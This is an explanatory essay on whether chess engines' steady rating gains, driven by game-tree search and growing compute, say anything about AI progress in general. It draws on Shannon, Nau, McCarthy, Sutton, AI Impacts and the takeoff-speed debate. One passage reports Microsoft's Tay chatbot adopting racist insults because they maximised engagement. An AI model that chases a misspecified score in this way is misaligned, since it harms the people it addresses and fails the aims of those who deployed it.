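# Is Chess an Unrepresentative Case of AI Progress Because It Rewards Search?

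## Game-tree search, chess ratings and the dispute over the chess record

Researchers in artificial intelligence (AI) have worked on chess programs since the late 1940s, and the programs' performance has been measured numerically for decades, which is not true of most of the field. The best programs played like beginners in the 1950s, one beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in a match in 1997, and programs have kept improving since. People who expect AI in general to improve gradually often cite that record. Others object that chess is an unusual game to generalise from because both players see everything, a computer can apply the rules exactly with very little computation, and looking further ahead reliably helps. They argue that faster machines therefore improve chess play more regularly than they would improve most kinds of thinking. Defenders of the comparison reply that Go, poker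 and language models depend on computing power in much the same way.

### How a chess engine chooses a move

The classical design for chess programs goes back to *Programming a Computer for Playing Chess*, by the mathematician Claude Shannon (1950). The paper starts from the game tree, the branching set of positions that legal moves can reach from the present one. A typical position offers about 30 legal moves, so two plies (one move by each player) already give around a thousand continuations, and a game of 40 moves a side gives something like 10^120. A machine that examined one continuation every microsecond would need more than 10^90 years to make its first move. The program therefore has to stop before the end of the game and estimate who stands better.

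An evaluation function supplies the estimate. Shannon's example gives a queen 9 points, a rook 5, a bishop or knight 3 and a pawn 1. The king gets 200 so that checkmate outweighs everything else. Each side loses half a point for each doubled, backward or isolated pawn and gains a tenth of a point for each legal move available. The score is White's total minus Black's, so a positive score favours White.

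The program then works backwards from these scores using a rule called minimax. White picks the move with the highest score, assuming Black will choose the reply that makes the score lowest. In Shannon's illustration, White has three moves and Black has three replies to each. The worst outcomes for White for each move are +1, −7 and −6. The other six scores in the table are invented.

| White's move | Reply 1 | Reply 2 | Reply 3 | Black's best reply gives |
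|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | +3 | +1 | +5 | +1 |
| B | −7 | +4 | +8 | −7 |
| C | +2 | −6 | +9 | −6 |

White plays A. Move C offers the chance of +9 and B the chance of +8, but only if Black blunders.

A program can find the same move as minimax with less work by using alpha-beta pruning, which skips positions that cannot affect the choice. Suppose it examines A first and finds that White can count on +1. The first reply to B scores −7, so Black can hold B below +1 and the program skips the other two replies. The first reply to C scores +2, which is above +1, so the program checks the second. That scores −6, which rules C out, and the program skips the third. It has scored six of the nine positions. The saving depends on the order in which the program examines the moves. If it had taken them in the order B, C, A, it would have had to score all nine.

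Looking three moves ahead for each side (six plies) means examining about 10^9 positions, which Shannon estimated would take more than 16 minutes per move even at one microsecond per position. With ideal move ordering, alpha-beta reduces that number to roughly its square root, some tens of thousands, or searches about twice as deep for the same work. Ideal ordering would require knowing the best moves beforehand, so real engines approximate it, for example by trying captures first. Each further ply still multiplies the work by a roughly constant factor, about 30 without pruning and between five and six in the ideal case. The argument that chess is a special domain builds on this exponential growth.

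Shannon also saw that the evaluation makes sense only in quiet positions. If the search stops after White captures a queen but before Black recaptures, the count wrongly shows White a queen ahead. He proposed following captures and checks until the position settles, and spending less time on pointless lines.

All the computing described so far is run-time compute, the amount of calculation a program does while choosing its move, which for chess engines is counted in positions examined. Training compute is the calculation done beforehand to fit a neural network. Shannon's machine used no training compute. He called its inability to learn from mistakes its chief weakness and suggested that a second program might one day adjust the weights in the evaluation according to the results of games, though he thought the methods then known were impractical. Modern engines do use a lot of training compute,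 so "more compute" can now mean either a longer search during the game or more training beforehand to improve how the engine evaluates positions.

### What "search-dominated" runs together

Critics who call chess search-dominated usually have several separable properties in mind. Most of these are missing from some other tasks, including a few that Shannon hoped chess would help researchers tackle.

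| Property | In chess | A task without it |
|---|---|---|
| Perfect information | Both players see the whole board and know every earlier move | Kriegspiel, a chess variant that hides the opponent's pieces |
| No chance | Nothing random happens once the players have their colours | Backgammon, which uses dice |
| An exact, cheap simulator | A short program lists the legal moves and computes each resulting position without error | Planning a real military campaign |
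| A clear final result | Every game ends in a win, a draw or a loss | Orchestrating a melody, where quality is a matter of degree |
| A cheap but only approximate evaluation of unfinished positions | Counting pieces gives a rough score that is right often enough to help | Nim, where an exact formula exists; Go, where counting pieces tells a player little |

The third and fifth rows are easy to confuse because a chess program does both in a few microseconds, but the rules are exact and the evaluation is a guess. A program with only the rules can play legal chess, but it can't judge which positions are worth reaching, because the rules assign a result only at the end of the game. Shannon played a few games against a program that picked its moves at random, and he generally gave checkmate within four or five moves. He took his own piece values from the accumulated experience of chess players,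 and said that a particular position could probably contradict any such principle.

Perfect information and exact rules make a deep search possible, but this last property makes it worthwhile. Nim, a game in which players take matches from piles, has all of the first four properties, but a formula shows who is winning. If you write the number of matches in each pile in binary and every column contains an even number of ones, the player about to move is in a losing position. A machine with that formula, like the one Westinghouse built and showed at the New York World's Fair, plays perfectly by looking one move ahead, so extra computing power would not improve its play. At the other extreme, if an evaluation had no relation to the truth, a search of twelve plies would be about as useless as a search of two, unless it reached the end of the game. Chess lies between these extremes because its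 evaluation is informative but imperfect, and a deeper search can refine it.

Chess does not require a player to search widely, either. The Dutch psychologist Adriaan de Groot asked masters to think aloud over a position, and in the case Shannon reports, the master considered 44 positions. The six-ply machine would consider about a billion. Shannon thought his machine relied too much on brute calculation and that a program that recognised typical patterns, as masters do, would be much more efficient. People who call chess "search-dominated" are therefore at least partly describing how engineers got computers to play it, and the description may owe less to the game itself.

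### Elo ratings and the Swedish list

Players and programs alike receive Elo ratings. The difference between two ratings predicts a result: if one player's rating is higher by d points, that player's expected score per game, with a draw counting as half a win, is

expected score = 1 / (1 + 10^(−d/400)).

For d = 200 this comes to 1 / (1 + 0.316), or about 0.76, so the stronger player should take about 76 points from 100 games. Every 400 points of rating difference multiply the odds by ten. Elo is therefore a logarithmic scale of odds, so calling the chess record linear because it forms a straight line on an Elo chart means that the odds grew exponentially.

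Only differences between Elo ratings are meaningful, and only among players who have met, directly or through common opponents. Engines now outclass people so far that their ratings are no longer tied to human ones. The testing site Stefan Pohl Computer Chess now calls its ratings "Celo", for computer Elo, and fixes the engine Stockfish 19 at 3905, while another well-known list puts Stockfish at about 3650.

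The usual source for historical computer chess ratings is the Swedish Chess Computer Association, which played programs against one another at tournament time limits on standard hardware until the end of 2023. Its leader at the end of 1984 was a dedicated chess computer with a 4 MHz processor, rated 1631. At the end of 2018 the leader was Stockfish 9, rated 3502. The top rating therefore rose by an average of 55 points a year.

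AI Impacts, a research group that studies how AI progress is likely to go, examined this series for sudden jumps. *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation* defines the size of a jump as the number of years the earlier trend would have needed to produce the same gain, minus the years that actually passed. For example, if a quantity has been rising by two units a year and then gains 200 in five years, it has made a hundred years of progress in five, a jump of 95 years. The group counts jumps of ten years or more as substantial and those of a hundred or more as large. *Historic trends in chess AI* reports no jump of ten years or more between 1984 and 2018, and one of four years in 2008.

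In the 2008 jump, the top rating rose from 2935 to 3238 in a year, against an earlier average of about 57 points a year. Those 303 points equal 5.3 years of ordinary progress, or a little over four years beyond what was expected for that year. (*Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI*, another page by AI Impacts, puts the same jump at a bit over five years and dates it to 2007. The difference in size is apparently because that page doesn't subtract the year that passed.) The Swedish testers moved some programs to a much faster computer at the same time as a new program, Deep Rybka 3, took the lead. Katja Grace, in a 2013 report that AI Impacts quotes, noticed that the average program on the list gained 120 points at the time, and that Rybka also produced huge jumps on other lists that had not changed their hardware. If the faster computer accounts for those 120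 points, about 180 of the 303 would be due to the new program.

The plateau after the jump gets less attention. The top rating rose only three points between 2008 and 2013, to 3241, which was slightly below where the old trend would have put it. The jump had brought forward about five years of progress.

The absence of a ten-year jump is less reassuring than it sounds. At 57 points a year, a jump eight years ahead of trend would mean a gain of about 510 points between one December and the next. By the Elo formula, the new leader would then expect to score 95% against the old one, yet the record would still contain no substantial discontinuity on this definition. The finding does rule out the far bigger breaks that AI Impacts has found in other technologies. Its *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015) lists ten events that clearly broke an established trend by more than a century of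 progress, and 53 smaller or less certain ones. The group looked for likely jumps, so these counts are weak evidence of how common jumps are. They do show that the method can detect jumps, and in chess it found one small one.

### How the chess record entered the takeoff debate

Takeoff is the period in which AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it, and writers on AI risk have argued for years over how fast and smooth it would be. In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson, who expected change over decades, debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, a theorist of AI risk who expected it in anything from hours to a few years. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano later took up the gradualist side and debated Yudkowsky in late 2021. Scott Alexander summarised their exchange in *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* (2022).

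Christiano forecasts that the world economy will double over some four-year interval before it first doubles within a single year. He reasons that anyone who can build an impressive thing today could probably have built a slightly less impressive version a little earlier, and that version would already have been useful. Yudkowsky answers that progress may look gradual in hindsight, once someone has found the right quantity to plot, and still be abrupt by the measures people care about. Alexander illustrates this with an AI whose effective IQ triples every year. Going from 5 to 15 leads to a paper in a minor journal, while going from 66 to 200 transforms society, even though the rate of progress is the same.

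The speed of takeoff matters because a gradual one would give people time to test systems somewhat weaker than the dangerous ones and to bring governments in, while in a sudden one they would have to rely on whatever they had prepared in advance. Christiano is a gradualist only by comparison, since he still gives a fast takeoff about a one in three chance.

Christiano and Yudkowsky both argue from precedent. Alexander lists chess engines among Christiano's preferred comparisons, along with the Industrial Revolution, ships, computers and world output. Yudkowsky's include nuclear weapons, the Wright brothers, the step from chimpanzees to humans, and AlphaGo, the DeepMind program that beat one of the world's best Go players in 2016. Alexander regards AlphaGo as a true break from earlier Go programs, though judging the size of that break requires looking at the Go ratings. He uses an old name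 for this style of argument, "reference class tennis", because AI can be compared with so many things that each side can always answer with another example.

Oddly, a board game appears on each of the two lists. Like chess, Go gives both players perfect information, involves no chance, has exact rules and ends in a clear result. If those four properties were enough to make progress smooth, progress in Go should have been as smooth as in chess, and Yudkowsky could not use it as an example. Either the fifth property, that positions can be evaluated with little computation, matters more than the rest, or the smoothness has causes outside the game, such as how many people were working on it and how quickly they could get better computers.

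### Three senses of "representative"

Some of the disagreement comes from the word "representative". Calling chess representative of AI progress may mean that other abilities respond to compute as chess does. The claimed relation for chess engines is log-linear, meaning that strength rises by a constant amount each time compute is multiplied by a constant factor. The Swedish list cannot establish this relation because it plots ratings against dates, and both the programs and the machines changed over time.

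The Swedish list bears on whether progress is smooth over time, which is a different claim from whether it is smooth as compute increases. A skill that improves smoothly with compute will improve smoothly over time only if compute also grows smoothly. Suppose a skill gains 100 points for every tenfold increase in compute. If the available compute grows tenfold every five years, the skill gains 20 points a year. If one well-funded project then uses a thousand times as much compute as anyone has before, the skill gains 300 points at once, about as much as the Swedish list gained in 2008, even though the relationship between compute and skill hasn't changed.

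AI Impacts estimates in *Time for AI to cross the human performance range in chess* (2020) that programs took about 49 years to get from the level of a human beginner to beyond the best human. The starting date, 1957, is uncertain. It comes from a chart by the roboticist Hans Moravec that shows a program rated around 800 that year, but AI Impacts could not find his sources, and another unsourced chart shows a machine rated above 1000 by about 1950. The end date is 2006, when the program Rybka reached 2902 on the Swedish list, higher than any human rating before or since. AI Impacts does not end the period in 1997, which would shorten it to 40 years, reasoning that one match win against Kasparov did not show that IBM's Deep Blue was the stronger player overall.

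Either figure is a long time, and gradualists can fairly cite it. But it reflects how quickly compute and programming ideas happened to reach chess in the second half of the twentieth century. If the imaginary skill received a tenfold increase in compute every year instead of every five years, it would improve along the same curve, just as smoothly, in a fifth of the time.

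## The case that chess is a special domain

A critic can derive the straight line on the chess chart from a few features of the game and one fact about computers. If the derivation is right, the line shows how performance on a task with those features improves as hardware steadily improves, and it gives little reason to expect the same of tasks without them.

### From positions examined to rating points

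Let b be the factor by which each extra ply multiplies an engine's work. A search to depth D then examines about

N = b^D

positions, so D = log N / log b. Ten times the compute always buys the same number of extra plies, 1 / log10(b), whether the engine was already searching four plies or twenty.

Now suppose that each extra ply is worth about the same number of rating points, k. Then

rating = constant + k × log10(N) / log10(b),

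which is log-linear in compute. If compute also grows by a constant percentage every year, the rating climbs along a straight line.

To put numbers in, start with the legal moves in a typical position. Shannon's figure was about 30 and the computer scientist John McCarthy's was about 40, so take 35. Ideal alpha-beta pruning reduces the multiplier to the square root of 35, about 5.9, and ten times the compute then buys about 1.3 plies. Thompson, Ge and Manso (2022), in *The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power*, found that a tenfold increase in compute went with a gain of 242 Elo points in programs from 1957 to 2019. That makes a ply worth about 187 points. The compute that programs used grew by 38% a year, or 0.14 of a tenfold increase, and 0.14 × 242 predicts a gain of about 34 points a year. The actual gain was 37.6. (The Swedish list rose faster, at 55 a year, but it starts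 in 1984 and covers different programs.)

The agreement between 34 and 37.6 is weaker evidence than it looks because all three inputs come from the same collection of programs. It mostly confirms that ratings in that collection kept pace with compute. The 242 points may also include some of the effect of better software in later programs. When planning its hardware, the Deep Blue team expected a tenfold speed-up to add about 200 points, which would give 28 points a year.

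The prediction also doesn't depend on how much search depth the extra compute adds. Without any pruning, ten times the compute would add only 0.65 of a ply, each ply would have to raise the rating by 374 points, and the prediction would still be 34 points a year. The figures therefore fit the claim that rating follows compute, but showing that this happens because engines look further ahead would take separate evidence of how much each ply raises the rating.

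### What each step relies on

A chess engine can use more compute to search deeper because it has an exact simulator of the game. Suppose instead that a program has to learn how the world responds to its actions, and that it predicts each next situation correctly 95% of the time, with independent errors. It will then predict a whole sequence of ten steps correctly 60% of the time, and a sequence of thirty steps only 21% of the time. More compute still lets the program search further ahead, but a growing share of that compute goes to situations that will never arise.

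AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself, can calculate exactly what the board will look like after each move. In *DeepMind's AlphaZero and The Real World* (2018), the robotics researcher Gregory Stein contrasted this with programs that predict the next frames of a video, which at the time struggled beyond the first few. Chelsea Finn, who was working on robot arms at Berkeley, gave a more practical example in Quanta Magazine's *Why Artificial Intelligence Like AlphaZero Has Trouble With the Real World* (2018). Her simulators captured basic physics well enough for an arm to start learning, but they missed the details of how surfaces touch, so a robot still needed real practice to screw on a bottle cap.

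The 95% calculation is too pessimistic for many tasks, because many errors don't affect the decision. A robot looking for the way out of an unfamiliar building can be wrong about the colour of every tile and still find the exit. Stein and his colleagues built a simulated robot that ignores such details. It treats each boundary between mapped and unmapped space as a possible move, estimates from experience how likely that boundary is to lead to the goal, and searches a tree of those moves and their outcomes. It reached its goal much sooner than a robot that treated all unknown space as open and kept going into offices. A good enough abstraction can therefore make part of the real world searchable in something like the way chess is. But somebody has to find the abstraction, and Stein conceded that his would be useless for washing dishes. There is no obvious reason to expect good abstractions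 to arrive on a fairly regular schedule, as hardware improvements do.

Minimax also starts from a known position. In two-player Texas hold'em, a player who has just received two cards faces 1,225 possible pairs in the opponent's hand. A program could assume each pair in turn and search as though all the cards were face up, but this can lead to bad decisions. Suppose £100 lies under one of two cups, and a player may either take £60 at once or lift one cup and keep whatever is there. Whichever cup the program assumes the money is under, it finds a move that wins £100. It therefore rejects the £60, although a player who can't see the money wins only £50 on average by lifting a cup. Deeper search or a faster computer would not correct this mistake, because the program has already searched to the end of the game.

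Noam Brown, a poker researcher then at Carnegie Mellon University, told Quanta Magazine that most strategic interactions in the real world involve hidden information and that most of the field had neglected it. Because poker hides cards, the derivation for chess can't simply carry over to it. Computers can still play such games well, as Brown's program Libratus showed when it beat four professionals in 2017.

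The link between search depth and rating depends on chess games having a clear result. Without wins and losses, there would be no Elo ratings to plot against depth, and a program would have no definite goal to search for. AlphaZero scored a win as +1, a draw as 0 and a loss as −1. A self-driving car has to deliver its passenger promptly while obeying the law and giving proper weight to human life, and someone has to combine those aims into a single score. Pedro Domingos, a computer scientist at the University of Washington who called games "a very, very unusual thing", gave the chatbot Tay as an example of what happens when the score is wrong. Microsoft released Tay in 2016 to engage people, but it came to use racist insults because they were the most engaging, and the company withdrew it within a day. More compute makes a program better at raising its score, which helps only to the extent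 that the score measures what people wanted.

The remaining ingredient, exponential growth in compute, has nothing to do with chess and was available to every other field of AI.

### When looking further ahead makes play worse

Until about 1980, researchers almost universally assumed that a deeper search gives better decisions. In *Pathology on Game Trees*, the computer scientist Dana Nau (1980) proved that it sometimes gives worse ones, an effect he called pathology. He described an infinite class of game trees with a very regular structure. Wherever the choice matters, the player has m correct moves and n incorrect ones, and the evaluation function makes independent errors from one position to the next. As the search deepens without reaching the end of the game, the chance of choosing correctly approaches m/(m + n) for nearly all such trees and patterns of error, which is the same as moving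 at random. This happens because the program takes maximums and minimums of unreliable scores over more plies, so the available moves increasingly end up with the same score and the program has to choose among them at random.

These trees are artificial, but Nau (1982), in *An Investigation of the Causes of Pathology in Games*, found the same effect in a playable game that Judea Pearl had devised for studying search. The players start with a board of randomly placed ones and zeros. The first player keeps either the left or the right half, the second keeps the top or bottom half of what remains, and they continue until one square is left. Whoever moved last wins if that square contains a one. Here is a small board on which Ann moves first and Ben last, so that Ann wants a zero:

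| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Row 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Row 2 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Row 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Row 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Counting ones is a sensible evaluation function, since fewer ones should be better for Ann. Looking one ply ahead, she sees two ones on the left and three on the right, so she correctly keeps the left. Whether Ben then keeps the top or the bottom, Ann can take a column of zeros and win. If she kept the right, Ben would win by keeping the top two rows, where both columns contain a one.

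If Ann instead looks two plies ahead, she expects Ben to keep the top two rows whichever half she chooses, because they contain more ones. The top left and top right blocks each contain two ones, so the scores are tied and Ann has to choose at random, even though she made the right choice when she looked less far ahead.

Ann is unlucky here, since a second ply helps slightly on average on boards of this size, though not on larger ones. Nau calculated how often a player chooses correctly with ten moves left, counting only positions in which one choice wins and the other loses. He then simulated a variant with the same moves and evaluation function, in which the strength of a position changes gradually.

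| Plies searched | Correct choices in Pearl's game | Correct choices in the gradual variant |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 67% | 88% |
| 2 | 67% | 90% |
| 4 | 66% | 93% |
| 6 | 65% | 96% |
| 8 | 58% | 98% |

Most of the decline in Pearl's game comes at the eighth ply, and with a ninth the player sees far enough to choose correctly every time. Still, searching seven extra plies made the decisions worse, even though it took exponentially more computation.

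The two games differ only in how Nau filled the board. In Pearl's game, each square is filled independently of the others. For the variant, Nau gave every move in the game tree a random value of +1 or −1, added up the values along the path to each final square, and put a one in that square if the total was positive. Positions that share most of their history therefore have similar prospects. Nau suggested that chess resembles the variant. A strong position usually leads to other strong positions, so the scores from a deeper search reinforce one another, whereas independent scores would tend to cancel out.

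He also tested a rival explanation, that deeper search works in chess because evaluation functions become more accurate near the end of a game. The evaluation in Pearl's game also improves, with a player looking one ply ahead choosing correctly 59% of the time with fifteen moves left and 95% with three left, but deeper search still made play worse. The chess programmers he consulted also told him that their evaluation functions were notoriously poor in endgames.

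According to Zuckerman et al., programs that searched deeper almost always played better in popular games such as chess and checkers, although no theoretical model had supported the belief that they would. But deeper search can also lead to worse decisions in real games. Nau, Luštrek and colleagues (2010), in *When is it better not to look ahead?*, found such cases in two chess endgames, a modified version of the board game kalah, and the 8-puzzle, a sliding-tile puzzle. They concluded that the problem was more common than people had thought. In chess, it is evidently still too rare to stop programs that search deeper from winning.

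Pearl's game has all the convenient properties usually credited to chess, from perfect information to a quickly computed evaluation that does better than guessing, yet they don't make deeper search worthwhile. For deeper search to be worthwhile in chess, neighbouring positions apparently must also resemble each other, so its straight line depends on more luck than its critics usually mention. But this resemblance is probably widespread, because most practical situations also change only a little from one moment to the next.

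### McCarthy's racing fruit flies

McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had a different reason for thinking the chess record misleading. Shortly after Deep Blue beat Kasparov, he reviewed a book on computer chess in *AI as Sport* (1997). He credited the Russian mathematician Alexander Kronrod with the 1965 remark that chess is the Drosophila of artificial intelligence, a reference to the fruit fly on which geneticists did much of their early work. McCarthy liked the comparison but thought that AI researchers had wasted the opportunity. He likened them to geneticists who had spent the years since 1910 breeding fruit flies to race, which would have produced some science but mainly very fast flies. McCarthy (1989) had already complained in a draft that chess programming had become more of a sport and a business than a science. At that time, the program Deep Thought had just beaten its first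 grandmaster, using millions of times as much computation as the grandmaster did.

McCarthy complained that programmers had substituted computer power for thought and neglected three human methods. First, people consider only the promising moves. Early programs did this too, but they sometimes discarded good moves, and from about 1969 the leading programs examined every move instead. McCarthy later added that, from what he had heard, Deep Blue did some selective pruning deep in its tree. Second, people remember that a move failed in a similar position and don't work it out again, while the programs of 1997 spent most of their time rejecting the same moves millions of times. Third, people divide a position into parts, such as the king's side and the queen's side, study each somewhat separately and then consider how they interact.

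To show how useful the last method is, McCarthy imagined "wide chess" on a board 8 squares by 32. He expected that people would play it almost as well as ordinary chess, but that programs would be unable to search it deeply. Rough arithmetic supports him. If an ordinary board offers 40 moves, one four times as wide offers perhaps 160. Without pruning, a four-ply search of the whole board examines 160^4 positions, about 655 million. Four separate four-ply searches, one for each quarter, examine about 10 million in total. The separate searches would miss interactions between quarters, but the full search has a worse problem, because its four plies have to cover the fighting in all four quarters at once. Wide chess has rules as exact as those of chess and no hidden information, yet raw search would be an inefficient way to play it.

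McCarthy criticized chess research more than chess itself. He believed that programs could play at champion level with vastly less computation, and he wanted tournaments to limit it severely, perhaps to one second a move on a single design of machine. If he was right, chess programs improved smoothly partly because programmers found that more powerful hardware made them stronger and kept upgrading it.

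François Chollet, then a deep-learning researcher at Google, raised a separate doubt in Quanta Magazine. He warned against overestimating the significance of game-playing programs because people are not very good at games, and he added that very simple, specialised tools can achieve a lot. This undermines the use of human champions as a yardstick, since a program may pass the best human at a game because the human standard is low. In that case, the date it does so is little guide to when programs will pass people at other work. Chollet's argument has no bearing on whether the program's rating rose smoothly.

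McCarthy's best real example was Go, where a player can have as many as 361 moves. He wrote that dividing up the board was "absolutely necessary" for Go and that nobody knew how to make computers do it well. That example now counts against his argument, because AlphaGo succeeded without a separate routine for dividing the board. Its neural networks may have learned to do something equivalent, but if so they learned it through training, which also takes a great deal of compute.

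That possibility exposes a gap in the derivation, which gives conditions under which strength will be log-linear in compute but doesn't show that a task which fails them will behave differently. Compute can also be used for more than looking further ahead. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, described the game programs of 2018 as decades-old strategies run with more computation, and much of that computation went into training. If engineers in other fields also tend to use whatever methods cheap hardware makes possible, the episode McCarthy described in his story of the racing flies may be fairly typical of AI.

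## The case that chess shows a general pattern

Richard Sutton, who works on reinforcement learning (training programs by rewarding good results), argued in *The Bitter Lesson* (2019) that over 70 years of AI research, general methods that exploit computation had beaten, by a large margin, methods built around human knowledge of a subject. He thought chess programmers had learned this before other branches of AI did, whereas McCarthy thought they had gone wrong by substituting computer power for thought. Sutton's explanation is that researchers tend to treat the available compute as fixed, because a typical project is short, so they try to improve their programs by building in their own knowledge. This works for a while, but then computing gets much cheaper and a simpler method that can use more of it overtakes theirs.

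Sutton's first example is chess, and his second is Go, where progress followed a similar pattern about twenty years later. His other two examples, speech recognition and computer vision, have no game tree. In the 1970s the American defence research agency DARPA sponsored a competition in speech recognition. Some entrants programmed in knowledge of words, speech sounds and the human vocal tract, but they lost to entrants whose statistical models did much more calculation. In computer vision, researchers once wrote programs that looked for edges or simple solid shapes, and later replaced them with neural networks that learn from images. Sutton concluded that search and learning both seem able to use any amount of compute. On this view, chess programmers were unusual in relying so heavily on search, but speech recognition also depends on compute, which it uses for training.

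In Sutton's account, built-in knowledge helps at first and then plateaus, and the breakthrough eventually comes from a rival approach that scales up computation. He doesn't claim that performance rises log-linearly with compute, or even smoothly, and progress in a field that followed that sequence would stall and then jump. Chess may have avoided this because its leading programmers gave up human-style selection of moves early on, whereas Go programmers took decades longer to find a search method that worked. *The Bitter Lesson* therefore gives more support to the claim that other fields depend on compute than to the claim that they will progress as steadily as chess did.

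The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied within days, in *A Better Lesson* (2019), that Sutton had overlooked where the human effort goes. Image-labelling networks work well partly because people designed them to recognise an object wherever it appears in the picture. People also choose each network's structure and label its training images. One network intended for self-driving cars classified a stop sign with tape on it as a 45 mph speed-limit sign. People know that stop signs are red, and Brooks blamed the error on the network having no built-in equivalent of the human ability to see a colour as the same in different light. If he is right, the gains on a graph of performance against compute also reflect a lot of human ingenuity that the graph does not measure.

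### Why equal gains might cost equal multiples of compute

A combination lock illustrates the theoretical argument for a general pattern. Each extra digit multiplies the number of combinations by ten, so someone who tries combinations ten times as fast can open a lock with only one more digit in the same time. The derivation for chess works the same way, with plies in place of digits. In many other problems, the number of possible answers also grows exponentially with the size of the problem. A moderate-sized protein, for example, might have 10^300 possible configurations, far more than the 10^120 games of chess that Shannon estimated. If a program has to search spaces like these, each further step in difficulty multiplies the compute required by a constant factor, whatever the subject.

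Learning can produce the same curve without any search through future positions. Suppose a program has to see a pattern a certain number of times to learn it, and there are a million patterns, with the nth most common appearing 1/n as often as the most common. A program that has learned the thousand most common patterns can handle 52% of the cases it meets. Learning the ten thousand most common raises this to 68%, and learning the hundred thousand most common raises it to 84%. Each step adds 16 percentage points and takes ten times as many examples, and so roughly ten times the training compute.

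In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, Yudkowsky (2013) describes the general view, which he doesn't hold, as one of several positions on how far an AI could improve itself. On this view, most search spaces are exponentially large and the easy gains soon run out, so an AI that puts w units of work into improving itself gets back only log w. Reinvesting the return hardly helps, so such an AI would never undergo an intelligence explosion. For example, if w is a million and the logarithms are to base ten, the first round yields 6 units, and the second, with 1,000,006 units of work, yields about 6.000003.

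But a vast number of possible answers is not enough to establish such returns. In most problems, unlike guessing the combination to a lock, a solver can tell when a guess is close. The essay *Complexity no Bar to AI* makes this objection using the travelling salesman problem, in which the goal is to find the shortest route through a list of cities. For one list of 1,904,711 cities, the number of possible routes has more than eleven million digits. Yet by 2007, researchers had found a route within 0.0474% of the shortest possible length. Finding the shortest route can take an enormous amount of computation, but a very good route is enough for many purposes.

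The learning example depends just as much on its assumptions. If the frequency of patterns fell with the square of their rank, so that the tenth most common appeared a hundredth as often as the first, the ten most common would cover about 94% of cases and ten times the compute would add very little. The theory therefore makes log-linear returns plausible across many subjects, but it takes measurements to show that any particular subject has them.

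### Chess, Go, weather, proteins and oil

Thompson and colleagues collected records of performance and compute in five domains: chess, Go, weather forecasting, protein folding and oil exploration. In the last three, a program has no opponent. For each domain, they fitted a straight line relating performance to the logarithm of compute.

Their chess data run from Alex Bernstein's 1957 program for an IBM mainframe to Komodo 13.1 in 2019. The ratings come from games against people until 2006 and from the World Computer Chess Championship after that, and they measured compute in positions examined per second. For Go, they inferred ratings from the ranks of the programs' human opponents and any handicap stones, and they measured compute in arithmetic operations per second from 1990 onwards. The weather data give the average error in temperature forecasts by NOAA, the American government's weather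 and ocean agency. The protein scores, from 0 to 100, indicate how closely a predicted structure matches the one found by experiment. For oil, they used the success rate of BP's exploratory offshore wells.

The last column of the table gives the results of a second, stricter test, which compares changes in performance with changes in compute from one data point to the next.

| Domain | Data points in main analysis | Gain from ten times the compute | Variation that compute accounts for | Gain in the stricter test |
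|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 31 | 242 Elo | 88% | 93 Elo |
| Go | 104 | 246 Elo | 49% | 209 Elo |
| Three-day temperature forecasts | 22 | 0.33°F less error | 94% | 0.21°F less error |
| Protein folding | 5 | 6.7 points | 87% | 7.5 points |
| BP's exploratory wells | 33 | 43 percentage points | 85% | 22 percentage points |

The gains in chess and Go are similar, but they are not really comparable because the chess figure is based on positions examined and the Go figure on arithmetic performed. An engine that uses a large neural network may examine fewer positions but do far more arithmetic on each, so it can look slow by the first measure and fast by the second. Factors other than compute also account for half the variation in Go strength, and individual programs typically fall about 400 Elo points above or below the fitted line.

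Weather forecasting gives the best support for a general pattern. Three-day forecasts missed the actual temperature by an average of 5.8°F in 1972 and 3.0°F in 2017. NOAA's compute grew about 51% a year over those 45 years, or roughly eight tenfold increases. At an estimated third of a degree per tenfold increase, the expected improvement is 2.7°F, and the actual improvement was 2.8°F. (This only checks the fit, since the estimate comes from the same data.) Longer-range forecasts improved at about the same rate, although compute accounts for less of the variation in them, 73% at seven days. Forecasters have only equations that approximate the atmosphere, and small errors in the starting conditions can lead to large errors later. Weather forecasting evidently got steady returns from compute without an exact simulator like the one the rules of chess provide.

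But an exponentially large game tree can't explain this. A weather model divides the atmosphere into blocks. Halving the length of each block in all three dimensions produces eight times as many blocks, so the work grows as the cube of the resolution, which is much slower than exponential growth. If all the extra compute went into finer resolution, each halving would reduce the error by about 0.3°F. (In practice, some of it goes into better physics or into running the model many times from slightly different starting conditions.) Explaining why each halving would give the same improvement requires looking at the atmosphere and at forecasters' methods. Weather forecasting and chess therefore have similar curves, apparently for different reasons.

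### What else improved along with compute

Compute rose over the same decades as almost everything else in these fields. The imaginary skill described earlier gains 100 points from each tenfold increase in compute, or 20 points a year. If better programs added another 20 points a year on the same hardware, the skill would gain 200 points every five years, while compute grew tenfold. A regression like the one for chess would then give an estimate of 200 points per tenfold increase in compute, twice the true figure, and compute would appear to explain all the variation.

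The stricter test is meant to avoid this by checking whether unusually large increases in compute coincided with unusually large gains. The result is weakest for chess, where the estimate falls from 242 Elo points to 93, with a 95% range of roughly −17 to 203, and compute accounts for only 3% of the variation. But typical errors are around 1,770 points, most of the distance from a beginner to the best engines, so the data are probably too noisy for the test to settle much. For weather, the effect is statistically clear only in the three-day forecasts. Thompson and colleagues point out that the test is demanding because it looks for an immediate effect, and programmers may need time to use new hardware well.

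Their main evidence that compute causes the improvement comes from experiments by people in each field. NOAA, for instance, can run a forecast for two hours instead of one and see whether it improves before asking for a computer twice as fast. They add that the owners of these systems spent hundreds of millions of dollars on computing, which would make little sense if it didn't help. These are good reasons to think that more compute improves performance, but they don't show that it accounts for all 242 Elo points or the full third of a degree.

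Thompson said in a 2022 *Q&A* with MIT News that users constantly redesign their algorithms to take advantage of 10 or 100 times more compute. The paper's conclusion likewise attributes the gains to compute and the changes in algorithms needed to exploit it. This is close to Brooks's position. It also means the regressions estimate what happens when compute rises and skilled people adapt to it. That may be the right quantity for forecasting a field as a whole, but it is not a property of search or learning alone.

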